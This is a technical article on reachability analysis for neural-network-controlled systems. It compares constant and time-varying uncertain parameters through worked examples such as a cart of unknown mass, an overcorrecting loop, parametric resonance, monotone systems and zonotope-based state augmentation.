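# Constant unknown parameters and time-varying disturbances in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

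## Two ways to model an uncertain plant parameter

Reachability analysis is a method for proving that a machine is safe. An analyst starts with a mathematical model of the machine and computes every state the model could enter from a given set of starting states. If none of those states is dangerous, the model is safe. Researchers have recently extended the method to machines controlled by neural networks, because a network's behaviour is hard to judge by inspecting it.

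A plant model contains physical quantities such as a mass, a friction coefficient, or an actuator gain, and often the analyst knows only an interval for one of them. Suppose a cart's mass is between one and two kilograms. The mass may be unknown but constant for the whole run, or it may vary over time, taking any value in the interval at each moment regardless of its earlier values. The sets of reachable states differ between these two cases, and a system that is provably safe for every constant mass can be unsafe when the mass varies.

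### The sampled closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant and its neural network controller together form the closed loop, which *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan et al., 2019) defines by a state space, a set of control inputs, a differential equation for the plant, the network, a control period and a set of start states. At the beginning of each control period, the network computes an input from the current state. The plant then runs under that one input until the period ends.

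For many purposes only the states at the update times matter, so *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) models the loop as an iteration in which the next state is a function of the current state and the network's output at that state. The safety property in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) requires that no reachable state lie in a forbidden set at any step and that every state reachable at the last step lie in a goal set.

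Exact answers are rarely available. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a loop ever reaches a target set, even when the plant simply takes the control input as its next state. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable, and the feedback repeats that step for as long as the machine runs. Their theorem concerns runs of unlimited length, but even over a fixed number of steps, the nonlinearities of the network and plant usually make the exact set intractable to compute. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually larger than it. Everett and colleagues point out that a safety proof for the enclosure also holds for the exact closed loop.

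### A cart of unknown mass

A small example makes the rest concrete. A cart stands at rest at position 0 on a straight track. A motor pushes it with a force u, which a network sets once per second from the cart's position s. Let v be the velocity and let p be one divided by the mass, so that a mass between 1 and 2 kg puts p in the interval P = [0.5, 1]. Under a constant force for one second the motion is

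s(k+1) = s(k) + v(k) + ½ p u(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + p u(k)

The network has two neurons and computes u = 2 − 8·max(0, s) + 8·max(0, s − 0.5). It pushes the cart forward with 2 newtons at the start and brakes with 2 newtons once the cart is at least half a metre along the track. A wall stands 2.2 metres from the start, and the question is whether the cart can be at or beyond it after two seconds.

### The two reachable sets

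Neither the definition in *ReachNN* nor the iteration of Schilling and Zimmermann has a place for p. Adding one gives the loop

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), p)

where x is the state, π the network and f the plant's motion over one control period. The parameter p lies in a known set P, and the start state x(0) lies in a known set X₀.

Under the constant-parameter model, the reachable set C(k) contains every state x(k) that the loop can reach from X₀ when p keeps the same value from P in all k steps. It is the union, over all values of p in P, of the sets of states reachable at step k with that value.

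Under the time-varying model, the reachable set V(k) contains every state x(k) that the loop can produce with some sequence p(0), p(1), …, p(k−1), where each entry may be any element of P. Because earlier values do not restrict p(k), the analyst can compute V(k+1) from V(k) alone, by applying f to every state in V(k) with every p in P. This method does not work for C(k), because continuing a run correctly requires knowing which value of p produced it, and a set of states does not contain that information. The usual remedy is to carry p along as an extra state.

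Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, compare the two definitions with a short example. Let x(k+1) = θx(k), where θ is either 1 or 2 and the initial state is 1. After two steps, a fixed θ gives {1, 4}. The step-by-step recursion gives {1, 2, 4}, since reaching 2 takes one step with θ = 2 and one with θ = 1. But if θ can be any number from 1 to 2, both definitions give the whole interval from 1 to 4.

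With the cart the sets do come apart, interval or not. After one second the cart is at s = p(0) with velocity 2p(0). That is at least half a metre along the track for every allowed mass, so the network brakes. After two seconds the position is 3p(0) − p(1) and the velocity is 2(p(0) − p(1)). If the mass is fixed, the two values of p are equal, the velocity is exactly zero, and the position is 2p, between 1 and 2 metres. The cart stops short of the wall whatever its mass. If the mass may change between the steps, the position can be anything from 0.5 to 2.5 metres and the velocity anything from −1 to 1 metre per second. The worst case is a cart that is light while it accelerates and heavy while it brakes. (For a mass that really changes in mid-run, the equations hold only if whatever joins or leaves the cart is moving at the cart's own speed.)

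### Which results carry over

The set C(k) always lies inside V(k). Every state in C(k) is reached from some start state under a single value p. The time-varying model allows the constant sequence p, p, …, p, which leads from the same start to the same state, so that state is also in V(k). The argument does not depend on the form of f or π, so it holds for any plant and any network.

After one step the two sets are equal, because p has taken only one value. From the second step on, they can differ only because of runs in which p changes.

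A safety proof under the time-varying model therefore also covers every constant parameter in P. If V(k) misses the forbidden set, so does its subset C(k), and if V(k) lies in the goal set, so does C(k). The same holds for any requirement on all runs, including stability over an infinite horizon. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses this for a pendulum whose motor does not deliver exactly the torque that the network commands. The error can be any amount up to 25 percent of the commanded torque and can change at every step. The paper notes that a stability certificate for this loop also covers every plant whose gain is a fixed factor between 0.75 and 1.25. The certificate therefore also guarantees a gain margin, which is classically defined for a constant gain.

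A safety proof that covers every constant value of a parameter does not necessarily hold when the parameter varies over time. For example, the cart is proven safe for two seconds with any constant mass between 1 and 2 kg. But if its mass is 1 kg in the first second and 2 kg in the next, it reaches 2.5 metres, which is beyond the wall.

Violations carry over from the constant model to the time-varying one, the opposite direction to proofs. For example, if the wall is moved to 1.8 metres, a cart with a fixed mass of 1 kg, which reaches 2 metres, would hit it. The time-varying model also allows this run, so it is a counterexample under both models. A search over constant values is therefore a quick first test even for an analyst who ultimately needs the time-varying guarantee. Any violation it finds shows that the guarantee fails, but if it finds none, runs in which the parameter varies could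 still violate the property.

### Conservatism in the model and in the enclosure

People often blame a failed proof on an overly conservative analysis. Conservatism here means the part of a computed set or model that corresponds to no behaviour of the real system. It has two sources with different remedies.

Model conservatism comes from the choice of allowed behaviours. If the cart's mass is fixed, the states in V(2) with nonzero velocity appear only because the model lets the mass change. Even a perfect algorithm would return them. Lew and Pavone call the larger set in their example "artificially more conservative", which is fair when the real θ is constant. If the real θ can switch between steps, the state 2 is reachable, and {1, 4} is wrong because it omits that state. Whether the extra states count as conservatism therefore depends on whether the real parameter can change, which cannot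 be calculated from the model.

Enclosure conservatism comes from computing the set roughly. Suppose the analyst tracks the cart with boxes, using separate intervals for position and velocity. After one second the position is in [0.5, 1] and the velocity in [1, 2]. Adding the intervals for the second step gives a position in [0.5, 2.5] and a velocity in [−1, 1]. This box has area 4 in the position-velocity plane. The exact time-varying set is a parallelogram of area 1 inside it, and the exact constant-parameter set is a line segment, which has no area. The box contains, for instance, a cart at 2.5 metres rolling backwards at 1 metre per second, which no sequence of masses can produce.

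The calculation gives the same box whether the mass is constant or changes over time, because the intervals don't track which value of p led to which velocity. It therefore combines a light cart's speed with a heavy cart's braking. An analyst who models the mass as constant has, without noticing, computed an enclosure for the time-varying model.

The link between state and control input can be lost in a similar way. One simple method bounds all the outputs the network could give over the current set of states, then applies both extremes to every state in the set. Everett and colleagues object that, outside pathological cases, no single state would receive both. Their method keeps the relation between measurement and control, and they report that it reduces conservatism fivefold compared with an earlier method, in 150 times less computation time. *POLAR-Express* (2023) states more generally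 that a tight enclosure has to track the dependencies between states through the whole loop and over several time steps. Another remedy is to split the initial set, enclose the states reachable from each piece, and take the union. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the rate at which the boxes grow to choose where and when to split. On one benchmark, they obtained sets 33 percent more accurate in a quarter of the time that the best earlier partitioning methods needed.

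Finer boxes do not change which runs the model allows. For the cart with the wall at 2.2 metres, they will never yield a proof under the time-varying model, because that model allows a run that passes the wall. Under the constant-parameter model, the same failed proof is a false alarm, and a better algorithm removes it. After a failed proof, it is therefore useful to look for an actual run that reaches the forbidden set and check whether p changes along it.

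The pendulum experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues shows how much the proof method alone can matter. They let the torque error change at every step and first certified stability by replacing the sine and the motor's saturation with quadratic bounds. This covered a region of area 0.80 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. A branch-and-bound verifier that works directly on the nonlinear equations certified an area of 6.0 for the same controller, certificate function and torque error. A larger certified region is better, and the whole factor of about 7.6 is due to the method. The experiment does not isolate the effect of letting the gain vary, since it had no version with a constant gain.

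Knowing that a quantity stays constant can also tighten an enclosure directly. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) treats a power grid in which load or generation jumps once by an unknown amount and then stays constant. The grid has a steady state for each possible jump size. Its motion relative to that steady state has no unknown input, so it is easier to bound. The method intersects these bounds with those from the general analysis to get a tighter enclosure.

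An analyst can also use both models in the same system. Lew and Pavone's formulation combines a fixed unknown parameter with a disturbance that changes at every step, as for a quadrotor carrying a payload of uncertain mass in a strong wind. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does the same in continuous time, with fixed unknown matrices and an input that may vary. It treats systems with time-varying parameters as a separate class and gives a separate algorithm for them.

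### Changes within a control period

A parameter that can vary at every step is still restricted. In the discrete loop, p(k) applies to the whole of step k, so the parameter is constant over each control period and can change only when the network updates. Real disturbances can also change between updates. In the continuous-time loop of Harapanahalli and colleagues, the network's output stays fixed between updates while the disturbance may follow any piecewise continuous curve within its bounds. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, likewise define the reachable set over all input signals that stay in the allowed set at every instant.

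The difference appears within the cart's first second, under a forward force of 2 newtons. If the mass stays constant, a cart that ends the second at 1.5 metres per second has travelled exactly 0.75 metres. If the mass switches from 1 to 2 kg at the half-second, the cart reaches the same speed after 0.875 metres, and if it switches from 2 to 1 kg, after 0.625 metres. The equality after one step therefore no longer holds. The inclusion still holds, because a constant is a special case of a value that can change once per period, which is a special case of a value that can change at any time. A proof for a freely varying signal therefore covers the other two cases, but a proof for once-per-period changes does not cover a mass that shifts at the half-second.

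Letting p vary freely also makes each step harder to compute. If p is constant during the period, the next state is a function of the current state and p, and for the cart we can write this function down. If p can vary within the period, infinitely many signals are possible, so the next state is no longer a function of the current state and a single value of p. *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (2018) addresses this problem for sampled systems with a constant control and a continuous disturbance. Computing a single step in these systems is itself a reachability problem, and the method uses an enclosure instead of the function.

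For linear systems, an enclosure for constant inputs can be extended to time-varying ones. A proof in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) divides a time step into short pieces, encloses the result of holding the input constant on each piece, and then lets the length of the pieces shrink to zero. The limit covers inputs that vary arbitrarily. How much is missed by holding the input constant over longer pieces depends on the system. In *Robustness under control sampling of reachability in fixed time*, Bourdin and Trélat (2020) prove that, under a regularity assumption, reachability in a fixed time is robust to holding control signals constant in this way. This result is useful for steering a system to a target, but a safety proof has to cover every signal, including those that fall outside the assumption. An analyst who expects the input to change within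 the control period therefore needs an enclosure computed for such changes.

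## How far apart the two reachable sets can be

Letting the cart's mass vary over time doubled the range of positions the cart could reach after two seconds, from 1 metre to 2. Some loops show no such difference, while in others the constant-parameter set shrinks towards a point and the time-varying set grows without limit. The bounds on the two sets are easiest to calculate for a linear loop with an unknown disturbance added to its motion, because both follow from the same list of numbers.

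### Two sums over the impulse response

Suppose that the plant is linear and that the network is also linear in the region where the loop operates. The assumption about the network is less restrictive than it sounds, because a ReLU network, built like the cart's from terms of the form max(0, ·), is exactly linear on each of a finite number of regions. An unknown quantity w of size at most d, such as a steady wind or an offset in the motor, acts on the loop at every step. The loop starts at zero, and x is one of the state variables.

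The impulse response h lists how x reacts to a single push of size one: h(0) is the value one step after the push, h(1) the value two steps after, and so on. In a linear loop the effects of separate pushes add up, so

x(k) = h(0)·w(k−1) + h(1)·w(k−2) + … + h(k−1)·w(0)

If w is constant, it factors out of the sum, and the farthest x(k) can be from zero is

d · |h(0) + h(1) + … + h(k−1)|

If w can change at every step, the worst sequence gives each push the sign of the h it multiplies. Every term is then positive, and the farthest x(k) can be from zero is

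d · (|h(0)| + |h(1)| + … + |h(k−1)|)

The two bounds are equal when h keeps the same sign over these k steps, and otherwise the second is larger. If a constant disturbance moves the state to the right now and to the left three steps later, the two effects partly cancel. A varying disturbance can change sign between those steps so that both effects move the state in the same direction. Uncertainty about the start state adds the same amount to both bounds, so it reduces their ratio without changing their difference.

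The second sum is a standard quantity in control theory. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) describes it as the largest output peak that any input with a peak of at most one can produce. For a run of unlimited length, the sum has infinitely many terms. Stopping after N terms underestimates it, so the truncated sum can't support a safety proof on its own. The paper therefore bounds the sum of the remaining terms from above and below. In a system with n states, these two bounds differ by a factor of at most 2n, and the difference between them shrinks to zero as N grows.

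A plot of the loop's response to a constant push shows both bounds. The constant-parameter bound is the curve's peak height. The time-varying bound is the total distance the curve travels up and down, since it moves by |h| at each step. *Norms of Signals*, from a control textbook by Boyd and Barratt, compares two controllers for the same plant this way. When the input jumps once and then stays constant, the output peaks at about the same height under both. When the input may take any shape between −1 and 1, the worst peak is almost three times as high under one controller as under the other, whose curve wiggles less. If the input's rate of change is also at most one, the worst peaks are about equal again.

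### A loop that overcorrects

A loop with a single state is enough to produce a large gap. Take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) + w(k), and a network whose slope around zero is −18. The closed loop is

x(k+1) = −0.8 x(k) + w(k)

and its impulse response is 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.512 and so on. The controller overcorrects: it sends every error to the other side of zero, slightly reduced.

Under a constant w = d, the state goes through d, 0.2d, 0.84d and 0.33d, never exceeds d, and settles at d/1.8, or about 0.56d. If w instead flips sign at every step, it always pushes the state toward the side of zero to which the controller is moving it. The distance from zero then grows through d, 1.8d, 2.44d and 2.95d, and approaches 5d. After ten steps the state can be 4.46d from zero, compared with 0.50d under a constant w.

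For this loop, the tail left out after 20 terms is 0.058d, which lies between Balakrishnan and Boyd's bounds of 0.032d and 0.064d.

Replacing −0.8 with a general factor a gives the impulse response 1, a, a², and so on. If a lies between 0 and 1, every term is positive, so the constant and time-varying models give the same bound, d(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a), which approaches d/(1 − a). If a lies between −1 and 0, the bound approaches d/(1 + |a|) for a constant disturbance and d/(1 − |a|) for a time-varying one. The ratio of the second limit to the first is 9 at a = −0.8 and tends to infinity as a approaches −1.

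The choice of disturbance model can therefore reverse a comparison between controllers. A network with slope −8 gives a = 0.2, and the disturbance can push the state to 1.25d whether it is constant or time-varying. An analyst who assumes a constant disturbance will prefer the slope of −18, which keeps the state within d. If the disturbance can vary, the slope of −8 is better because its bound on the state is four times smaller.

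These figures hold only while the state stays where the network has that slope. Suppose the network's output saturates at ±9, which happens once x is 0.5 from zero, and let d be 0.2. The linear formula gives a limit of 1.0 for a varying disturbance, but the true limit is 0.6 because the saturated network overcorrects less strongly beyond 0.5. A constant disturbance still moves the state no further than 0.2. With d = 1, the linear formula underestimates how far the state can go. The saturated controller can move the state by only 0.9 per step, less than the disturbance can, so even a constant w can drive the state away indefinitely.

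### A damped oscillator

Overcorrection in the scalar loop comes from the delay between updates. Loops with position and velocity can overshoot without any delay, because the machine is still moving when it reaches its target. Consider a 1 kg cart whose network pulls it back towards zero in proportion to its position and brakes in proportion to its velocity, updating so often that the control period does not matter. Near the target the motion is

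x″ = −ω²x − 2zωx′ + ω²w

where ω sets the speed of oscillation and z is the damping ratio. At z = 0 the cart would swing forever, and from z = 1 upwards it returns without overshoot. The disturbance w is scaled so that a constant w brings the cart to rest at x = w. Engineers call this distance the static deflection, and it serves as the unit below.

When a constant force of full strength switches on, the cart starts one unit away from its new rest point and swings past it. The overshoot is a fraction

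σ = exp(−πz/√(1 − z²))

of the distance it started from, so the peak is 1 + σ.

A varying force can do better by reversing each time the cart stops to turn around. Suppose the cart stops at distance g on one side. The force flips, and the rest point jumps to distance 1 on the other side. The cart now starts g + 1 away from it and overshoots by σ(g + 1), so it next stops at distance 1 + σ + σg. With z = 0.1, σ is 0.73 and the successive stops are at 1.73, 2.99, 3.91 and 4.58. They approach the distance that this rule leaves unchanged:

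(1 + σ)/(1 − σ) = coth(πz/(2√(1 − z²)))

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. Andrievsky, in *Computation of the Excitability Index for Linear Oscillators*, derives this amplitude and proves that no other bounded force achieves more over an unlimited time. The worst force always pushes in the direction of motion, which makes it a square wave with the oscillator's own period. The problem of finding the largest deviation of a linear system under a bounded disturbance bears the name of B. V. Bulgakov, and in the analytical solution of Zhermolenko (2012), in *On maximal deviation of linear system*, the worst disturbance likewise acts as a relay, jumping between its extremes.

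| Damping ratio z | Peak, constant force | Bound, varying force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 12.74 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 6.39 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 2.19 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The ratio is 1/(1 − σ), so it depends only on the overshoot. For a controller tuned to z = 0.7, using the time-varying model barely enlarges the reachable set, but at z = 0.1 the result depends heavily on which model the analyst uses. Testing with sine waves can underestimate the largest displacement. At z = 0.1, the worst steady sine wave moves the cart 5.03 units, about a fifth less than the square wave does.

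The gap between the two sets also depends on the length of the run. Until the cart first stops, the impulse response for position keeps one sign, so the two position bounds are equal. At z = 0.1, the bound for the varying force takes six half-swings to reach 85 percent of its eventual value, so a proof over a short horizon may show little difference between the sets.

One state variable can have a gap while another has none. At z = 1, under a constant force, the cart approaches its rest point from one side, and the position bounds for constant and varying forces are equal at all times. But the cart's velocity rises and then falls back to zero, so its total rise and fall is twice its peak, and a varying force can produce twice the speed that a constant one can. The amplifier circuit in *Norms of Signals* has the same response up to scale. A constant input of 1 volt gives an output that peaks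 at 0.74 volts and fades to zero, and once start-up effects have died away, the circuit does not amplify a sine wave of any frequency. But an input that never exceeds 1 volt can drive the output arbitrarily close to 1.47 volts. The textbook warns that engineers may be tempted to conclude from the sine-wave figure that the amplifier will not saturate.

### A parameter that multiplies the state

The unknowns considered so far are added to the dynamics. In a stable linear loop, such an unknown has a bounded effect whether it is constant or varies over time, and the ratio between the two bounds is finite. Changing a parameter that multiplies the state, such as a spring's stiffness, does not move the equilibrium, a property that *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) calls a standard assumption in this kind of analysis. But if the parameter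 varies over time, it can destabilize a loop that is stable for each of the parameter's constant values.

Take an oscillator with no outside force, unit mass and 5 percent damping (z = 0.05 at a stiffness of 1). For every constant positive stiffness its swings die out. Now let the stiffness switch between k_low and k_high, and ignore the damping for a moment. The mass stops at distance X from the centre. On the way in, the stiffness is high, so the mass reaches the centre with energy ½·k_high·X². On the way out, the stiffness is low, so the mass travels until ½·k_low·X′² equals the same energy. It stops at

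X′ = X·√(k_high/k_low)

which is farther out than where it began. Each half-swing repeats the gain.

Damping counteracts this growth. A damping ratio z of 5 percent reduces the amplitude by a factor of about exp(−πz) = 0.855 per half-swing, so the swings grow if √(k_high/k_low) exceeds 1/0.855 = 1.17. This requires a stiffness ratio above 1.37, or switching by about ±16 percent around the middle value. Switching also lengthens each half-swing slightly, so damping acts for longer, and an exact calculation puts the threshold at 15.7 percent. In general, the threshold is close to tanh(πz), or roughly 3z when damping is light.

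Above the threshold, the gap between the two reachable sets grows without limit. If the stiffness can vary by ±30 percent, the worst switching makes each half-swing 16 percent wider than the last, so the amplitude doubles in five half-swings, while under any constant stiffness in the same range it keeps shrinking. The gap is also considerable below the threshold. At ±10 percent, the worst switching leaves 57 percent of the amplitude after ten half-swings, while a constant stiffness leaves at most 22 percent.

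Physicists call this effect parametric resonance. *Dynamics of 2D Material Membranes* (2021), a review of vibrating sheets a few atoms thick, derives the condition for a stiffness that varies as a sine wave at twice the natural frequency: the relative variation must exceed 2/Q, where the quality factor Q equals 1/(2z). At 5 percent damping this is ±20 percent. Abrupt switching needs only ±15.7 percent, because a square wave contains a sine wave 4/π times its own height. In very lightly damped systems, a tiny variation is enough. *A Magnetic Torsional Pendulum for Exploring Forced Resonance* (2026) reports a pendulum that began to oscillate when the modulation of its magnetic field reached about 0.6 percent. That was below the 2/Q threshold calculated from the measured damping, and the paper attributes the difference to damping that weakens at small amplitudes.

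Ordinary simulation can easily miss such a run, because the switches have to come at the right moments, four times per full swing. Klett, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *A Numerical Method to Compute Stability Margins of Switching Linear Systems*, observe that simulations often look stable even when the parameter range is wide enough for some signal to make the system diverge. They search for that signal deliberately, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every run of a stable system. At each instant, their method picks the parameter value that makes this function fall most slowly or rise fastest, which is always one of the two extremes. For certain systems with two states, *Stability of Planar Switched Systems* reduces the stability question to one worst trajectory, which at every moment heads outwards as directly as the available motions allow. In the oscillator,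 this rule gives exactly the switches at the centre and at the turning points.

Not every changing parameter is dangerous in this way. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) gives the mass of a rocket as an example of a time-varying parameter, which falls as the engine burns propellant. If the mass on a spring only falls, and the departing material leaves at the mass's own speed, the swings cannot grow, because the ratio of stiffness to mass never returns to its low value to repeat the cycle. The time-varying model still allows the mass to jump back up, so an analyst who uses it will find growth that cannot occur in this system. When jumps do recur, their spacing affects stability. *Stability analysis of LPV systems with piecewise differentiable parameters* (2017) computes how far apart they must be to guarantee stability in one example, and the required spacing increases when the parameter also drifts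 faster between jumps.

### Actuator gain as a stiffness

A machine under a neural network needs no physical spring for this to happen. Let a 1 kg cart have a little friction, and let its network push it towards a target with a force that falls by 1 newton for every metre to the right. The motor delivers g times the commanded force, where g is close to 1 but uncertain. Near the target the motion is

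x″ = −g·x − 0.1x′

This is the oscillator with 5 percent damping, and the actuator gain g is its stiffness. The cart settles if g is any positive constant. But if g can switch by ±16 percent, perhaps because other equipment draws on the same power supply, some sequence of switches makes the cart swing wider and wider, at least until it leaves the region where the network is linear.

If the network supplies the damping as well as the pull, g multiplies both. The threshold falls only slightly, from 15.7 to about 15.5 percent, because the network's output consists mostly of the pull.

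The control period has a larger effect. Holding an input for T seconds acts roughly like delaying it by T/2, and a delayed pull towards the target adds energy to the oscillation. For the cart, this lowers the damping ratio by about T/4. If the network updates ten times per second, the damping ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the threshold for g drops to about 8 percent.

Controllers that stabilise an unstable plant are even more sensitive to parameter errors. Gravity acts on an upright pendulum like a spring of negative stiffness, pushing it away from the vertical. The net stiffness is the difference between the network's pull towards the vertical and gravity's push. If the pull is twice as strong as the push, an 8 percent error in the motor torque changes the net stiffness by 16 percent.

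### Loops with no gap in their bounds

An analyst can predict from the equations that both models will give the same bounds if the closed loop is monotone. The loop x(k+1) = F(x(k), p(k)), where F includes the network, is monotone if raising any component of x or p never lowers any component of F. Suppose three runs start at the same state, with p held at its lowest value in the first, varying freely in the second, and held at its highest value in the third. The second run then stays between the other two in every component, because applying F preserves this ordering at each step. Every run with varying p is therefore bounded by two runs with constant p, so C(k) and V(k) have the same bounding box, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the set.

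In *Monotone Control Systems*, Angeli and Sontag develop the continuous-time theory and apply it to cell biology. They define a system with inputs as monotone if a larger start state and a larger input signal always lead to a larger state. Outputs for a varying input then lie between the outputs for the two constant inputs that bound its range. This property first drew them to monotone systems. They note that earlier work had applied a similar definition to constant parameters but had not used its implications for varying inputs.

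Their theorem turns the definition into a test on the differential equation that doesn't require solving it. In its simplest form, the test requires that increasing one state never lowers the rate of change of any other state, and that increasing an input never lowers any state's rate of change. A state's effect on its own rate may have either sign. The analyst can also reverse the direction in which some states or inputs count as larger, as long as one choice of directions works everywhere.

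A heated room passes the test. Its only state is the temperature, and the unknown parameter is how fast heat leaks through the walls. As long as the room is warmer than the air outside, a leakier wall always lowers the temperature. The leak rate multiplies the state, as the stiffness did, but letting it vary over time does not widen the range of reachable temperatures.

The bounding boxes can be equal while the sets inside them differ. Water flows into one tank at a rate p between 0 and 1, drains from it into a second tank, and drains from there to waste. With suitable units the levels follow

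x₁′ = p − x₁

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

Both tanks start empty. The system is monotone, and neither level can exceed 1, whether the inflow is constant or time-varying. With any constant inflow, the second tank's level never exceeds the first's. But if the inflow runs at full rate for a long time and then stops, the first tank drains sooner, and the second tank's level can exceed the first's by as much as 0.37. The constant and time-varying models therefore give the same answer for a safety requirement that limits each level separately, but may give different answers for one that compares the two levels.

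Feedback often makes a loop fail the sign test, for reasons that have little to do with neural networks. A higher velocity raises the rate of change of position, so that influence is positive. A controller that holds a cart at a position pushes it harder to the left the farther it is to the right, so the influence of position on velocity is negative. Reversing the direction of either state flips both signs, so no choice of directions passes the test. The same restoring push also lets the cart overshoot.

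An uncertain mass or actuator gain causes a second failure, because its effect changes sign with the control input. A lighter cart gains more speed when the network pushes it forwards and loses more when the network brakes, so changing p in one direction cannot raise the speed in both phases. The bounding boxes of the two reachable sets agree during the first second, before any braking, even if the mass changes within that second. Some plants fail even without a controller. In the Dubins car, a vehicle model with constant speed and variable heading, the same turn can increase or decrease a coordinate depending on the car's current heading.

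Sampling adds a condition that the continuous-time test does not have. The scalar plant x + 0.1u is monotone in its state only if the network's slope is at least −10. A slope of −8 meets this condition and a slope of −18 does not, which is consistent with their respective bounds of 1.25d and 5d. For a nonlinear network, the slope must be at least −10 at every state the loop can visit.

When the test fails, order can still give bounds, though they may be loose. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) track a lower and an upper bound for every state together, which doubles the number of variables. Where an increase in one state pushes another down, the upper bound of the first enters the equation for the lower bound of the second. The resulting box is valid for disturbances that vary in time, but it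 can be far too wide. For the oscillator with 5 percent damping and a fixed stiffness of 1, the method turns the restoring pull into a term that widens the box, so the widths grow about twentyfold per half-swing even though every actual run dies out.

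## Computing with a parameter that stays constant

The usual way to compute C(k) is state augmentation, which adds p as an extra state. This is exact in theory, but in practice it helps only if the enclosure preserves the dependence between x and p.

### State augmentation

The augmented state is the pair (x, p), which may start anywhere in X₀ × P. One control period then has four steps:

1. The network receives x and returns u = π(x).
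2. The analyst joins u to the pair it came from, which gives (x, p, u).
3. The plant runs for one period, so x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), p(k)).
4. The parameter keeps its value, so p(k+1) = p(k). In continuous time the equation is dp/dt = 0.

In every run of this larger system, p keeps the same value throughout, and each value in P occurs in some run. Dropping p from the pairs reachable after k periods therefore leaves exactly C(k).

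The network normally does not receive p, since a controller rarely has a sensor for a friction coefficient or a motor gain. The parameter affects the network only through the state, one period late, because p changes x(1), and x(1) changes the next control input. Some software passes the whole state vector, including p, to the network. The analyst then has to add a column of zeros for p to the first weight matrix, or the analysis will be of a different controller.

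Tools for analyzing neural network control loops already use the same technique for the control input. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) append the input u to the state with derivative zero, because it stays constant between two updates. At the end of each period, their algorithm discards u and computes a new one. A constant plant parameter needs the same treatment, except that the algorithm must never discard it.

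The *Manual* of the reachability toolbox CORA, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, describes two ways to handle a parameter p in a nonlinear plant. The user can declare p as a parameter and label it constant or time-varying, or model a constant p as a state with derivative zero and a varying p as an uncertain input. The manual leaves open which way gives better results. The toolbox treats a parameter as constant by default, so omitting the label gives the weaker of the two guarantees. The toolbox's polynomial algorithm, which Kochdumper and colleagues use for neural loops, does not yet accept a declared parameter that ranges over a set, so an analyst who wants to use it has to augment the state.

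### Why augmentation gains nothing with boxes

We return to the overcorrecting loop x(k+1) = −0.8x(k) + w, which starts at zero and has a constant w of size at most d. We add w to the state and enclose the pair (x, w) in a box.

After one step, x and w both lie in [−d, d], and the box contains every combination of the two. Since x(1) equals w, only the pairs on the diagonal are reachable. The box also contains the pair x = −d, w = d, from which the next state is 0.8d + d = 1.8d. This bound and those at later steps match the bounds for a disturbance that varies at every step, and they approach 5d. The interval for w is still correct, but the box has lost the relation between w and x.

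Now write w = dε, where ε is a symbol for one unknown number between −1 and 1, and calculate with the symbol:

x(1) = dε

x(2) = −0.8dε + dε = 0.2dε

x(3) = −0.16dε + dε = 0.84dε

The bound after two steps is 0.2d, which is the true value. The analyst still needs intervals, for instance to check whether the state can reach a forbidden set, but must not use them to compute the next step.

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, which numerical analysts call the dependency problem. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, illustrate it with a symbol s between −1 and 1. The difference s − s is 0, but subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2]. They also give a two-step example with a held control input, x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u, where x(0)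 and u both lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3] for x(2). If x(0) and u are kept as symbols, u cancels and x(2) equals x(0), so x(2) lies in [−1, 1].

### Symbols with identifiers

Trapiello and colleagues store every quantity in the loop as a centre plus a weighted sum of such symbols, each identified by a number. The resulting set is a zonotope, a convex and centrally symmetric shape. To add two quantities, the algorithm adds the weights of symbols with the same number and keeps the other symbols as separate terms.

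For the cart with a mass between 1 and 2 kg, p = 0.75 + 0.25ε. The network starts with a push of 2 newtons, so after one second

s(1) = 0.75 + 0.25ε

v(1) = 1.5 + 0.5ε

Both of the network's neurons are active for every allowed mass, because s(1) is at least 0.5. The network is therefore linear here, and its output is

u = 2 − 8(0.75 + 0.25ε) + 8(0.25 + 0.25ε) = −2

The symbol cancels, and the second plant step gives s(2) = 1.5 + 0.5ε and v(2) = 0. The cart ends at rest between 1 and 2 metres from the start, so the proof that it stays short of the wall at 2.2 metres succeeds. The box calculation gave a range of 0.5 to 2.5 metres.

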